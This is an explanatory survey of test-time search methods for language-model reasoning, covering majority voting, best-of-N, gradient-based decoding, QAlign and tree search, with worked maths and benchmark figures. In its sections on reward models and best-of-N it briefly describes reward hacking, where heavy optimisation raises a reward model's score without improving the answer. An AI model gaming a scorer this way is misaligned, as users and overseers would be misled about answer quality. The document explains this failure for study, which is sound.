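# Test-time search for language-model reasoning: using reward values and using reward gradients

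## What a test-time search looks for and what it learns from a reward

Test-time search is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. These methods spend more computation on each question. A program uses the model to produce several answers, or several versions of one answer, then scores them and uses the scores to decide what to return or what to try next. Researchers also call this test-time scaling or inference-time scaling. Most of the work dates from 2022 or later, and much of it uses mathematics problems, where a right answer is easy to recognise. The methods range from a majority vote over sampled answers to procedures that use the derivative of a score to adjust numbers inside the model other than its weights.

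Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, treat training and search as two separate optimisations. Training adjusts the weights over a large body of data so that the model does well on average. Search starts from the trained model and optimises the answer to one question, and nothing it finds carries over to the next.

In this kind of search, a program outside the model selects among candidates. Current models also learn to explore, check and backtrack within a single long stretch of reasoning that they write before answering. The two combine easily, because a search can treat each stretch of reasoning, however long, as one candidate.

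### How a generator writes an answer

The language model that writes the candidate answers is the generator. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any text so far, the generator computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

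Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the generator again on the longer text.

Temperature controls how much the choice of token varies. If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, the leading token has a probability of 0.67 at T = 1, 0.87 at T = 0.5 and 0.51 at T = 2. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time and can't supply different candidates to compare. But too much variety can produce nonsense. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Large Language Models* continue "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France" under greedy decoding and with "accordion Tuesday gravel" under unrestricted sampling. Practical systems therefore often sample only from the most probable tokens, for instance the top 40.

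In chain of thought, the generator writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. In an example from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a car park has 3 cars and 2 more arrive, and the model writes down the 3, the 2 and the sum before answering 5. These steps matter for search because they are where solutions to the same question diverge. A rollout is one continuation sampled from the generator all the way to a final answer. Two rollouts from one question may reach the same answer by different routes or reach different answers. The paper introduced self-consistency, which samples many rollouts and returns the most common final answer.

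### Where the score comes from

Most other methods need something that scores a candidate. The most dependable scorer is an exact checker, a program that returns right or wrong, such as one that runs code against its tests. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later survey from the same group, concludes that tree search works best on tasks with reliable checks of this sort. However, a checker needs something to check against. On a benchmark, a program can compare the final number with an answer key, but a user with a new algebra problem has no key. Outside benchmarks, exact checking helps only where verifying an answer is easier than finding one.

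A reward model is a trained network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers that look better. It can score answers to any question, including questions nobody has solved. But the score is an estimate, so a search that optimizes it heavily can raise the score without improving the answer, a failure called reward hacking.

The generator can also score its own work. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) prompts the generator to rate its partial solutions or vote between them. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses several such signals, including the probability of the token "Yes" when the generator is asked whether a reasoning step is correct. Self-scoring needs no second model or extra training data, but the generator may make the same errors when scoring as when writing. In their self-consistency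 work, Wang and colleagues found that their language model's probabilities separated correct from incorrect solutions poorly.

An outcome reward scores only the complete answer, while a process reward scores each intermediate step. If a twenty-step solution goes wrong at step two, the outcome reward is low, but only after all twenty steps, and it doesn't show where the error occurred. A good process reward drops at step two, so the search can abandon the attempt and use the saved computation elsewhere. Process rewards are harder to get right because the scorer has to judge a partial solution before its consequences appear.

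### The problem as a maximisation

Write x for the question, y for a response and r(y|x) for the reward of that response. The search then looks for

y* = the y that maximises r(y|x), over all possible token sequences.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from this formulation in *∇-Reasoner*, a paper on gradient-based decoding, and point out that it can't be solved by enumeration because the number of sequences equals the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a short worked solution of 200 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

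Choosing one token at a time reduces each decision to a single pass over the vocabulary, but how good a token is depends on the continuations that follow it, so judging it properly requires looking ahead to complete answers. Greedy decoding doesn't look ahead, so it can choose the most probable token even when that token leads to a solution that later fails.

What makes search feasible at all is the generator. It concentrates its probability on a tiny part of the space, the part that reads like sensible attempts at the question, and methods such as best-of-N (sample N answers, return the one with the highest reward) never leave that part. Their candidates are all things the generator would plausibly have written. A method that edits an answer to raise its reward loses this protection, since the highest-scoring sequence under a reward model could well be nonsense that the model never met in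 training. Wang and colleagues therefore have ∇-Reasoner maximise a sum:

λ · r(y|x) + log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the generator assigns to the response, and the constant λ sets the weight of the reward relative to plausibility. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms in its method, SEA (Simple Energy Adaptation). These methods look for a high reward among answers that are likely under the generator, so "maximise r" describes their goal only loosely.

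### Values, slopes and the case in between

A zeroth-order search uses only the values of the reward, which it compares across candidate answers. A first-order search uses the reward's gradient, which gives, for each number representing the answer, how much the reward would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. The terms come from optimisation theory, where a method's order is the order of the derivative it uses.

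First-order search needs a continuous stand-in for the text, usually the logits, because text is discrete and a token cannot be changed by a small amount. It also needs a reward with a useful slope. Reward models generally have one because they are neural networks, but exact checkers do not. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022), a paper on robot control, shows the problem in its simplest form. Its example is a function that is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, the same shape as a right-or-wrong checker. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so every sampled gradient is zero, however many samples one averages. But once random noise blurs the threshold, the average of the function does have a slope, so the zero estimate is wrong even though all the samples agree.

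Between the two kinds sits a technique that people often file in the wrong place, because it computes a gradient and yet never needs the slope of the reward. Suppose a method can adjust some numbers z inside the generator, such as a hidden state (the vector of activations that the network holds for a token). The expected reward of an answer sampled under z is

J(z) = Σ_y π(y|x, z) · r(y|x).

Only the probability π depends on z; the reward of a finished answer is a fixed number. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, it follows that

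∇J(z) = E[ r(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x, z) ],

where E is the average over sampled answers. This is the score-function gradient, which the reinforcement-learning literature also calls REINFORCE or the policy gradient. To estimate it, a program samples an answer, asks for its reward, computes by backpropagation which change in z would make that same answer more likely, and scales the change by the reward. Backpropagation runs through the generator and stops there.

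For example, suppose a generator has two possible answers and gives the right one with probability p, where p is the logistic function of a single number z. A checker returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so the expected reward is p, and its slope in z is p(1 − p). Sampling the right answer contributes 1 × (1 − p) to the estimate of that slope, and sampling the wrong one contributes 0. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is exactly p(1 − p), even though the checker has no slope. When p is small, however, a single sample gives a poor estimate. At p = 0.1 the true slope is 0.09, but on average nine samples in ten contribute 0 and the other contributes 0.9.

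Suh and colleagues therefore class the score-function gradient as a zeroth-order estimate. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that the estimator uses only the reward's value, not its local shape. The reward need not be differentiable or even continuous, but the resulting estimate is noisier.

Three recent methods use reward values, although their terminology can suggest that they use reward gradients. *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, LatentSeek, as a "gradient-guided search", and the name of the method in *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is short for "gradient through circuit". Both methods differentiate the generator's log-probabilities and multiply the result by a reward value. LTPO (Latent Thought Policy Optimization), from *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025), is even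 further from first-order search because it doesn't differentiate the generator either. It adds Gaussian noise to a few vectors placed after the prompt, measures a reward, and moves the vectors along the noise in proportion to that reward. The log-probability in its formula belongs to the Gaussian, and its gradient is the noise divided by the variance. The definition is therefore slightly wider than the two-answer example suggests, because the log-probability is that of whatever distribution the method samples from, which is usually the generator.

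The two kinds of gradient often estimate the same quantity, so the distinction between them can matter less than it seems to. Asadulaev and colleagues give a condition under which they agree on average, which is that the reward is differentiable and sampling amounts to adding noise to a mean. LTPO nearly meets it. Ye and colleagues call their reward non-differentiable, but they compute it from the generator's output probabilities on continuous input vectors, and such a function is differentiable almost everywhere. A first-order version of LTPO looks possible, and in expectation it would move the vectors the same way. But agreement on average helps little when a search takes one sample per step, as LTPO does, or stops after a handful of steps. In those cases, it matters a good deal whether an evaluation returns a reward value or a gradient.

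### Ten methods by what they receive and what they change

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which introduced GGRO, sorts reward-guided methods by whether they work on whole responses, segments or single tokens. The table adds a category for methods that alter hidden states, since they fit none of these, and lists what each method gets from the reward.

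| Method | What it receives from the reward | What it changes | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | No reward; a count of matching final answers | Whole answer, by selection | Zeroth |
| Best-of-N | One value per complete answer | Whole answer, by selection | Zeroth |
| Tree-of-thought | The generator's own ratings or votes on partial solutions | Step | Zeroth |
| Reasoning-as-planning | A value per step, from the generator's probabilities, its self-checks or task rules | Step | Zeroth |
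| LatentSeek | One value per complete answer, which the generator assigns itself | Hidden states behind the first part of the answer | Zeroth, by score-function gradient |
| LTPO | One confidence value per trial | Hidden state: extra vectors after the prompt | Zeroth, by score-function gradient |
| GradCuit | One value per complete answer | Hidden state: vectors inserted at a middle layer | Zeroth, by score-function gradient |
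| SEA | Gradient | Logits of every token in the answer | First |
| GGRO | Gradient to pick inserted tokens; value to choose among segments | Token, then segment | First, with selection by value |
| ∇-Reasoner | Gradient to propose a token; value to accept or reject it | Next token | First, with selection by value |

Unlike the other methods, self-consistency has no reward model. However, the share of votes for an answer can be treated as a reward computed from the samples themselves. Reasoning-as-planning does this with one of its step rewards, which is the proportion of sampled answers that agree with the most frequent one.

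The methods in the last two rows use both reward values and reward gradients. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to continuous numbers, but swapping one token for another is a large jump, so a token chosen using the gradient can lower the reward. GGRO and ∇-Reasoner both let the generator continue from the proposed token and then compare reward values before accepting it. SEA follows the gradient for a fixed number of steps, adding some random noise but not comparing reward values, and then decodes the final logits.

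## Sampling many answers and choosing one

Self-consistency and best-of-N both sample N rollouts independently from the generator for one question, at a temperature high enough that the rollouts vary. The methods differ only in the final choice. Self-consistency takes a vote, while best-of-N uses a reward model's score. Neither method edits an answer or uses one attempt to guide the next, so all N rollouts can run in parallel.

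### The original self-consistency experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the vote in their 2022 self-consistency paper, on language models with 20 billion to 540 billion weights. For arithmetic, each prompt opened with eight hand-written worked examples, so the model would copy their format and finish with "The answer is" and a number. The program sampled 40 rollouts and counted how often each final number appeared. The baseline was one greedy answer from the same model.

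On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the vote raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, the largest model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. LaMDA-137B went from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2-20B only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting made no difference in some cases where a model could barely do the task. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% with or without the vote, and LaMDA stayed at 8.2%.

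Wang and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that correct solutions can take different routes but end at the same answer, whereas wrong ones tend to end at different answers. If so, the vote needs rollouts that differ from one another, and one of their comparisons supports this. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, UL2's accuracy rose from 19.7% with one sampled rollout to 25.3% with ten. With beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step and so produces similar answers, accuracy fell from 23.6% with one beam to 16.1% with ten. Beam search with one beam is greedy decoding, so a single sampled rollout did worse than the greedy answer, and the first few votes only made up for the randomness that sampling had added.

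Picking the rollout to which the generator gave the highest probability improved accuracy much less than voting did with the same number of samples. The winning answer was right more often when a larger share of rollouts agreed with it, so a user can read a split vote as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Even in 2022, five or ten rollouts gave most of the gain from sampling many answers. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains level off early on recent models, whose sampled answers differ from each other less.

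### Coverage and selection

Any method of this type succeeds only if at least one of the N rollouts is right and it then picks a right one.

The chance that at least one rollout is right is the coverage. If a single rollout is right with probability p, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Coverage is the chance that at least one of N rollouts is correct. For a hard question that each rollout has a 1% chance of answering correctly (p = 0.01), coverage is about 8% at N = 8, 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. It reaches 50% at about 0.69/p rollouts, which is 69 here.

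The formula applies to one question at a time, and using an average p overestimates coverage. Suppose that for half the questions in a benchmark, each sample has a 0.02 probability of being correct, and that the generator can never solve the rest. Its average p is 0.01, as before, but at N = 256 its coverage is just under 50% instead of 92%, and more samples cannot raise it above 50%.

Selection is the chance that the method returns a right answer, given that the sample contains one. Accuracy is coverage times selection. An exact checker makes selection perfect, so only coverage matters for a programmer who can run tests. Without an exact checker, the method sometimes returns a wrong answer even when the sample contains a right one, so accuracy is lower than coverage.

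*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) compared ways of choosing among five answers sampled per question from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The questions came from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. A selector that always picked a right answer when there was one would have scored 91.0%. Majority voting scored 85.4%, and the alternatives, including reward models and a language model acting as judge, scored between 75.8% and 82.9%. Majority voting's lead over the best alternative is within the margin of error, but the gap between it and the perfect selector is not.

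Coverage can be high even when wrong answers far outnumber the right one. At p = 0.01 and N = 256, the right answer appears two or three times on average. Voting selects it only if no wrong answer appears more often, whereas best-of-N with a good reward model can select it even if it appears only once. This gives best-of-N an advantage in principle, but the actual benefit depends on the reward model. In the ∇-Reasoner experiments, Wang and colleagues ran both methods with eight samples on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator, best-of-N scored 77.8% and voting scored 76.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, best-of-N scored 52.2% and voting scored 54.8%.

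### Where a majority vote converges

As the number of samples N grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the probability that the generator gives that answer. The vote therefore converges to the generator's most common answer, whether or not it is right. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the law of large numbers to prove that the chance that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one tends to 1 if the right answer is more probable and to 0 if it is less probable.

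Coverage and voting can behave differently, for example when a generator always gives one of two answers to a question, one right and one wrong.

| Rollouts | Coverage, p = 0.4 | Vote is right, p = 0.4 | Vote is right, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 98% |

If each rollout has a probability p = 0.4 of being correct, adding rollouts makes a majority vote less accurate, even though the sample almost certainly contains the right answer. At p = 0.6, adding rollouts makes the vote more accurate. On a benchmark, voting therefore pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%, and the overall score tends to rise when more questions have p above 0.5.

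The right answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other single answer, even without a majority. If the generator is right 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the vote converges to the right answer as the number of samples grows.

How fast the vote settles depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound: if A is the number of different answers the generator can give, then the vote returns the most common one with probability at least

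1 − (A − 1) · exp(−Nγ²/2).

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of rollouts that the bound requires. With four possible answers, a guarantee of 95% takes 52 rollouts at a margin of 0.4 and 819 at a margin of 0.1. The bound is loose. For the two-answer generator at p = 0.6, it guarantees only 87% at 101 rollouts, where the true figure is 98%. But the number of rollouts actually needed also rises as the margin shrinks.

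Komiyama and colleagues sample one answer at a time and stop once the evidence for the leading answer is strong enough. They measure that evidence with a Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the votes so far are if the leader is the generator's most common answer to how probable they are if it isn't. Three agreeing answers may be enough to stop, while a split vote requires more samples. On MATH-500 with GPT-OSS-20B, the adaptive version needed three samples on average to match a fixed ten, and about ten to match a fixed hundred. The saving in tokens was smaller because questions where sampling stops early tend to have short answers.

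Adaptive stopping reaches the vote's limit with fewer samples but doesn't change that limit. Mixing samples from different models can change it. Suppose one model gives the right answer 40% of the time, wrong answer X 50% and wrong answer Y 10%, while a second model also gives the right answer 40% of the time but gives X 10% and Y 50%. Voting on samples from either model alone converges to a wrong answer. If half the samples come from each model, the right answer appears 40% of the time and X and Y 30% each, so the vote converges to the right answer. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) reports a real case of this kind on a problem from the 2024 AIME.

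Mixing models has a modest measured effect. On the 2025 AIME, Komiyama and colleagues report a limiting accuracy of 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, 73.0% for a weaker Nvidia model, and 93.3% for the best mixture of the two, which is one more of the thirty problems than GPT-OSS-20B alone. When they chose the weights on the 2024 test and applied them to the 2025 test, mixtures of three models matched or beat their strongest member in 106 of 165 combinations.

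### Why best-of-N slows down

Best-of-N keeps the sample with the highest reward so far and discards the rest. If the samples are drawn independently from the same distribution and no two rewards tie, the nth sample has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones, regardless of the generator or reward model.

The N samples are independent draws from one distribution. Assume that no two have exactly the same reward. Then among the first k samples, each is equally likely to be the best, so the k-th sample is the best so far with probability 1/k. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of improvements:

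1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

For N = 8 the sum is 2.7, so on average 2.7 samples improve on the best answer so far. The other 5.3, or 66% of the total, use just as much compute per sample without improving it. This count treats the first sample as an improvement because it has no earlier answer to beat. If the first sample is excluded, 75% of the remaining seven bring no improvement. In the ∇-Reasoner experiments, the share of plain samples that brought no improvement was 65.9% to 66.9% across three generators, very close to the predicted 66%.

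The sum grows roughly like the logarithm of N. It is 4.7 at N = 64 and 6.1 at N = 256, so each doubling of the number of samples adds about 0.7 expected improvements. After N samples, the chance that at least one of the next m will beat the best so far is m/(N + m). A search that has drawn 100 samples therefore needs another 100 for an even chance of finding a better one.

The improvements also get smaller as more answers are sampled. If the rewards are normally distributed, the best of 8 samples is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 64 about 2.3, and the best of 256 about 2.8. Going from 64 to 256 samples takes four times as much computation and raises the expected best reward by about half a standard deviation.

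All of this is about the reward model's score, and accuracy can behave differently. An exact checker marks each answer only right or wrong, so almost every sample ties with another, and the best score improves only once, at the first right answer. When a reward model is used instead, a higher-scoring answer found late in sampling may be better, or the reward model may just overrate it.

Sampling is also limited to the answers the generator produces. Lin and Zhang's main argument for using gradients is that choosing among samples can't recover good answers where they are rare. Even so, best-of-N with 64 samples raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 84.0% to 92.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 44.1% to 52.5% on the harder MMLU-Pro. But MMLU-Pro is multiple choice with up to ten options, and 64 blind guesses among ten options would include the right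 one 99.9% of the time. Unless the generator almost never picks the right option, most of the remaining errors on MMLU-Pro therefore probably occurred because the reward model scored a wrong answer above a right one in the sample.

### When best-of-N is optimal

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how good best-of-N can be with an imperfect reward model. It compares best-of-N with every method that samples answers from the generator and uses their scores and probabilities. The paper measures best-of-N's regret, which is how much worse its answers truly are than those from a hypothetical better generator.

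Two quantities determine the regret. One is ε, the typical size (root mean square) of the reward model's error on the generator's own answers. The other, C, measures how far the better generator is from the actual one. To compute C, take answers from the better generator and average the ratio between the probability that it gives each answer and the probability that the actual generator gives it. If the good answers are ones that the generator seldom writes, C is large. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

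regret ≲ C/N + √N · ε.

The term C/N falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The term √N · ε rises with N. Each of the N draws has the same small chance of producing a particular answer, so best-of-N can multiply that answer's probability by at most N. The average squared error on the answers it returns is therefore at most N times the average squared error on ordinary answers, so the typical error is at most √N · ε. Choosing the highest score tends to select answers that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that the error does grow this way in the worst case.

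The best N balances the two terms. With C near 1, this gives N ≈ ε^(−2/3) and a regret of about ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method has a regret of about ε. For ε = 0.001, the regrets are about 0.01 and 0.001, a tenfold gap. No choice of N closes this gap, because N sets both how hard the method searches for good answers and how heavily it relies on the reward model.

The gap disappears when answers are either right or wrong. The better generator can then be taken to be the actual one restricted to its right answers. It gives every right answer 1/p times its usual probability, so the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two generators never exceeds 1/p. The term C/N then shrinks to exp(−pN), which is almost the same as (1 − p)^N, the chance that coverage fails. With N around (1/p) log(1/ε), best-of-N is therefore as good as any method of its class, again up to constants and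 logarithms. Most reasoning benchmarks score only the final answer, so this result applies to them.

For tasks with graded rewards, Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism as an alternative to best-of-N. It sets a threshold from the sampled rewards and accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds the threshold. A separate setting controls the degree of caution, so increasing N no longer makes the method rely more on the reward model. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, it should have little advantage over best-of-N with a well-chosen N, and in most of their tests the difference was within the noise. For example, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy on the MATH benchmark by a relative 41.7% and InferenceTimePessimism by 41.5%.

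Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much the gap matters for graded rewards. (Block is an author of both papers.) They argue that the natural measure of success is the win rate, the share of comparisons that an answer wins, because reward models usually learn from pairs of answers labeled with which one is better. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the squared error but not the win rate or the answer that best-of-N returns. Under this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on a few rare answers whose true reward is very high, and rare answers have little effect on the win rate.

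The two papers disagree about whether the size of a reward means anything beyond its rank. The case for ranks is strong for essays and chat replies, because nobody ever observes their "true" reward. For right-or-wrong answers, the two measures coincide and the papers reach the same conclusions.

In both papers, too large an N still does harm, and the best N depends on p and ε, which a user can't observe for a new question. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block sample N answers and return one at random from the top 1/M by reward. With N = 256 and M = 16, they pick at random from the 16 answers with the highest rewards. The user still has to choose M, but once it is fixed, increasing N only makes the estimate of the cutoff for the top 1/M more accurate.

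These optimality results cover only methods that sample complete answers and score them. They don't limit how well a method can do if it scores partial solutions or uses the reward's gradient, because the proofs assume that information isn't available.

### The case for sampling from a fixed target

Best-of-N and voting fail in different ways. The vote ignores the reward model and settles on whatever the generator says most often, while best-of-N relies on the reward model more and more heavily as N grows. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, propose to combine them. They first fix a target distribution,

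target(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(r(y|x)/β),

where β sets how much the reward counts. The logarithm of this expression is the sum of reward and log-probability that SEA and ∇-Reasoner maximise, with λ equal to 1/β. Faria and Smith don't look for its peak. They draw many samples from the distribution and take a majority vote over them.

One objection to best-of-N is that its target distribution changes with N. If the rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, best-of-N behaves roughly like a single draw from the model's distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β), with a β that shrinks as N grows. An approximate formula gives β of about 0.8σ at N = 8, 0.45σ at N = 64 and 0.32σ at N = 1,024. With a fixed β, extra computation would only bring the samples closer to the same target.

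Independent rollouts follow the generator's own distribution rather than the target, so QAlign builds a chain of answers instead. It starts with an ordinary rollout, picks a random position in it and has the generator rewrite everything after that position. If the new version has the same length, QAlign always accepts it when the reward rises, and accepts it with probability exp(−d/β) when the reward falls by d. At β = 1, a version that scores one point lower is therefore accepted 37% of the time. A correction factor accounts for changes in length. This rule is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant, and over many steps the answers in the chain follow the target. QAlign only needs the generator to continue a given text and does not need access to its probabilities.

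For the two-answer generator from the table, a plain vote converges to the wrong answer at p = 0.4, but weighting the votes by reward can correct this. If the reward model scores right answers one point higher than wrong ones and β = 1, the weights become 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 for the right answer and 0.6 for the wrong one. The right answer then has 64% of the target and wins the vote. Any gap above 0.41 points would be enough. Fixing the target stops the drift, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher, even a generator with p = 0.6 ends up with the wrong answer.

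In their broadest test, Faria and Smith gave each method 1,024 samples per question from Tülu3-8B-SFT, an open model, and used a general-purpose reward model. Averaged over five benchmarks, best-of-N scored 53.5%, majority voting 62.3% and QAlign 67.1%. A vote that weights independent rollouts by exp(r/β), which has the same target as QAlign but doesn't use its chain, scored 59.2%. The weighted vote's average is low largely because of one instruction-following benchmark, where answers are open-ended and the method compares them by word overlap. On the other four benchmarks, the weighted vote beat majority voting by about two points on average, and QAlign beat both on every one.

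The comparison puts best-of-N at a disadvantage. A budget of 1,024 is far beyond the point where it does best with that reward model, and the optimality results apply only to a well-chosen N. When Faria and Smith trained a reward model specifically for grade-school mathematics, best-of-N did better than QAlign at intermediate budgets on GSM8K, before its error rate began to rise. Their evidence favors QAlign most strongly for a user with a large budget, a mediocre reward model and no way of telling when to stop sampling.

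## Tree search over partial solutions

Tree search evaluates a rollout while it is being written, whereas self-consistency and best-of-N evaluate it only once it is finished. The generator writes one step at a time, and a program scores each partial solution, continues the promising ones and drops the rest. The question is the root of the tree, each branch adds a step, and a path from the root to a leaf is one attempt at a solution.

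Checking partial solutions can greatly reduce the number of steps a program has to generate. Suppose that a solution takes four steps, that the generator gets each step right half the time, and that one wrong step ruins the answer. A rollout is then right with probability 1/16, so the program needs 16 rollouts on average, or 64 steps, to get a right answer. If a perfect scorer checks each step as it appears, the program only has to repeat the steps that fail. It then needs two tries per step on average, or 8 steps in all. For a ten-step solution, the averages are 10,240 steps without the scorer and 20 with it. In practice, scorers make mistakes, and solutions don't always divide into steps that are simply right or wrong.

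### Tree-of-thought

The main test for tree-of-thought in 2023 was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each once, to reach 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Yao and colleagues treated each equation as a step, so the tree has three levels. At each level, the program gives GPT-4 the remaining numbers and prompts it for possible next equations. It then prompts GPT-4 to rate whether the numbers left after each equation can still reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings per candidate and keeps the best five partial solutions. This is a beam search that ranks candidates by rating instead of by token probability.

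On 100 of the harder games, tree-of-thought solved 74%, a single chain of thought solved 4%, and a majority vote over 100 chains solved 9%. At least one of the 100 chains was correct in only 49% of the games, so no method of choosing among them could have matched the tree search. Tree-of-thought generated fewer tokens per game than the 100 chains (about 5,500 against 6,700) but cost more at the prices of the time (74 cents against 47).

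After the first equation, about 60% of the chains could no longer reach a correct answer, but the generator finished them anyway. Tree search could abandon them at that point.

The game suits tree search unusually well because it takes only a few short steps and a partial solution is just two or three numbers. Judging a partial solution takes little skill. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose the equations and the weaker GPT-3.5 rate them, the success rate was 64%. With the roles swapped, it was 31%, so the quality of the proposals mattered more here than that of the ratings. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) likewise concludes that larger models excel at generating steps but not at telling good ones from bad.

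A beam search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first search that can backtrack. It follows the most promising word until GPT-4 rates some remaining clue as impossible to fill, then goes back and tries the next candidate. This got 60% of words right, compared with 20% without backtracking and 41.5% without the "impossible" ratings. But GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct grid as impossible because it didn't recognise a rare or obsolete word. With the ratings switched off, the search found full solutions to three puzzles that the complete method had missed.

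### Reasoning-as-planning

Tree-of-thought evaluates a partial solution using the generator's assessment of it when it first appears, whereas Monte Carlo tree search uses the results of continuing from it. Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search for computer Go, and it later became a core part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In their 2025 survey, Wei and colleagues explain that language-model reasoning has no opponent, so the search looks for one good sequence of steps instead of a strategy that holds up against an opponent's best replies.

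In reasoning-as-planning, Hao and colleagues use the generator both to propose the next step and to simulate the situation it leads to. In a block-stacking puzzle, it suggests a move and then describes the new arrangement. The program repeats a cycle of four phases until its budget runs out.

*Select.* Starting at the root, the program walks down the tree, at each point taking the step with the highest value of

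Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

Here s is the current partial solution and a is a possible next step. Q(s, a) estimates the reward that follows from taking a, N(s) is the number of times the search has passed through s, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken a from s. The second term is a bonus for steps the search has rarely taken, and the constant w sets its size. This rule is called UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees".

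*Expand.* At a tip of the tree, the generator proposes several next steps, and the program adds them as new branches.

*Simulate.* The program continues from a new branch to a final answer, usually with a cheaper scoring rule.

*Back up.* The resulting reward updates Q and the visit counts of every step on the path.

Suppose the search in the Game of 24 example has run four times with w = 1 and has tried two opening equations.

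| Opening step | Numbers left | Q | Times tried | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.68 | 1.38 |
| B: 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.58 |

Opening A is a dead end, since no combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24, but the generator's ratings of its own steps have overvalued it. The program still selects B because B has had only one try. It expands B with 4 + 4 = 8 and 10 − 4 = 6, and the second gets the higher rating. The simulation continues to 4 × 6 = 24 and earns a reward of 1. If Q is a plain average, B's value rises to (0.40 + 1)/2 = 0.70 with two tries. On the next cycle the totals are 1.43 for A and 1.60 for B, so the program selects B again.

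Suppose the generator makes an arithmetic error during the simulation and writes 4 × 6 = 20. The reward is 0, so B's value falls to 0.20 and its total to 1.10, and the search returns to the dead end. A's bonus shrinks with every visit, so further cycles would eventually bring the search back to B, but each cycle uses computation.

In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues recommend backing up the maximum reward when an exact checker supplies the rewards, as in programming, and the average when rewards are noisy. One verified success shows that a branch is good, whereas one high score from a reward model may be a fluke.

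Hao and colleagues tested the method on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, with LLaMA-33B as the generator. The 201 test cases needed two, four or six moves.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Any of ten chains correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| One chain, GPT-4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| Reasoning-as-planning, 10 cycles | 100% | 86% | 26% |
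| Reasoning-as-planning, 20 cycles | 100% | 88% | 42% |

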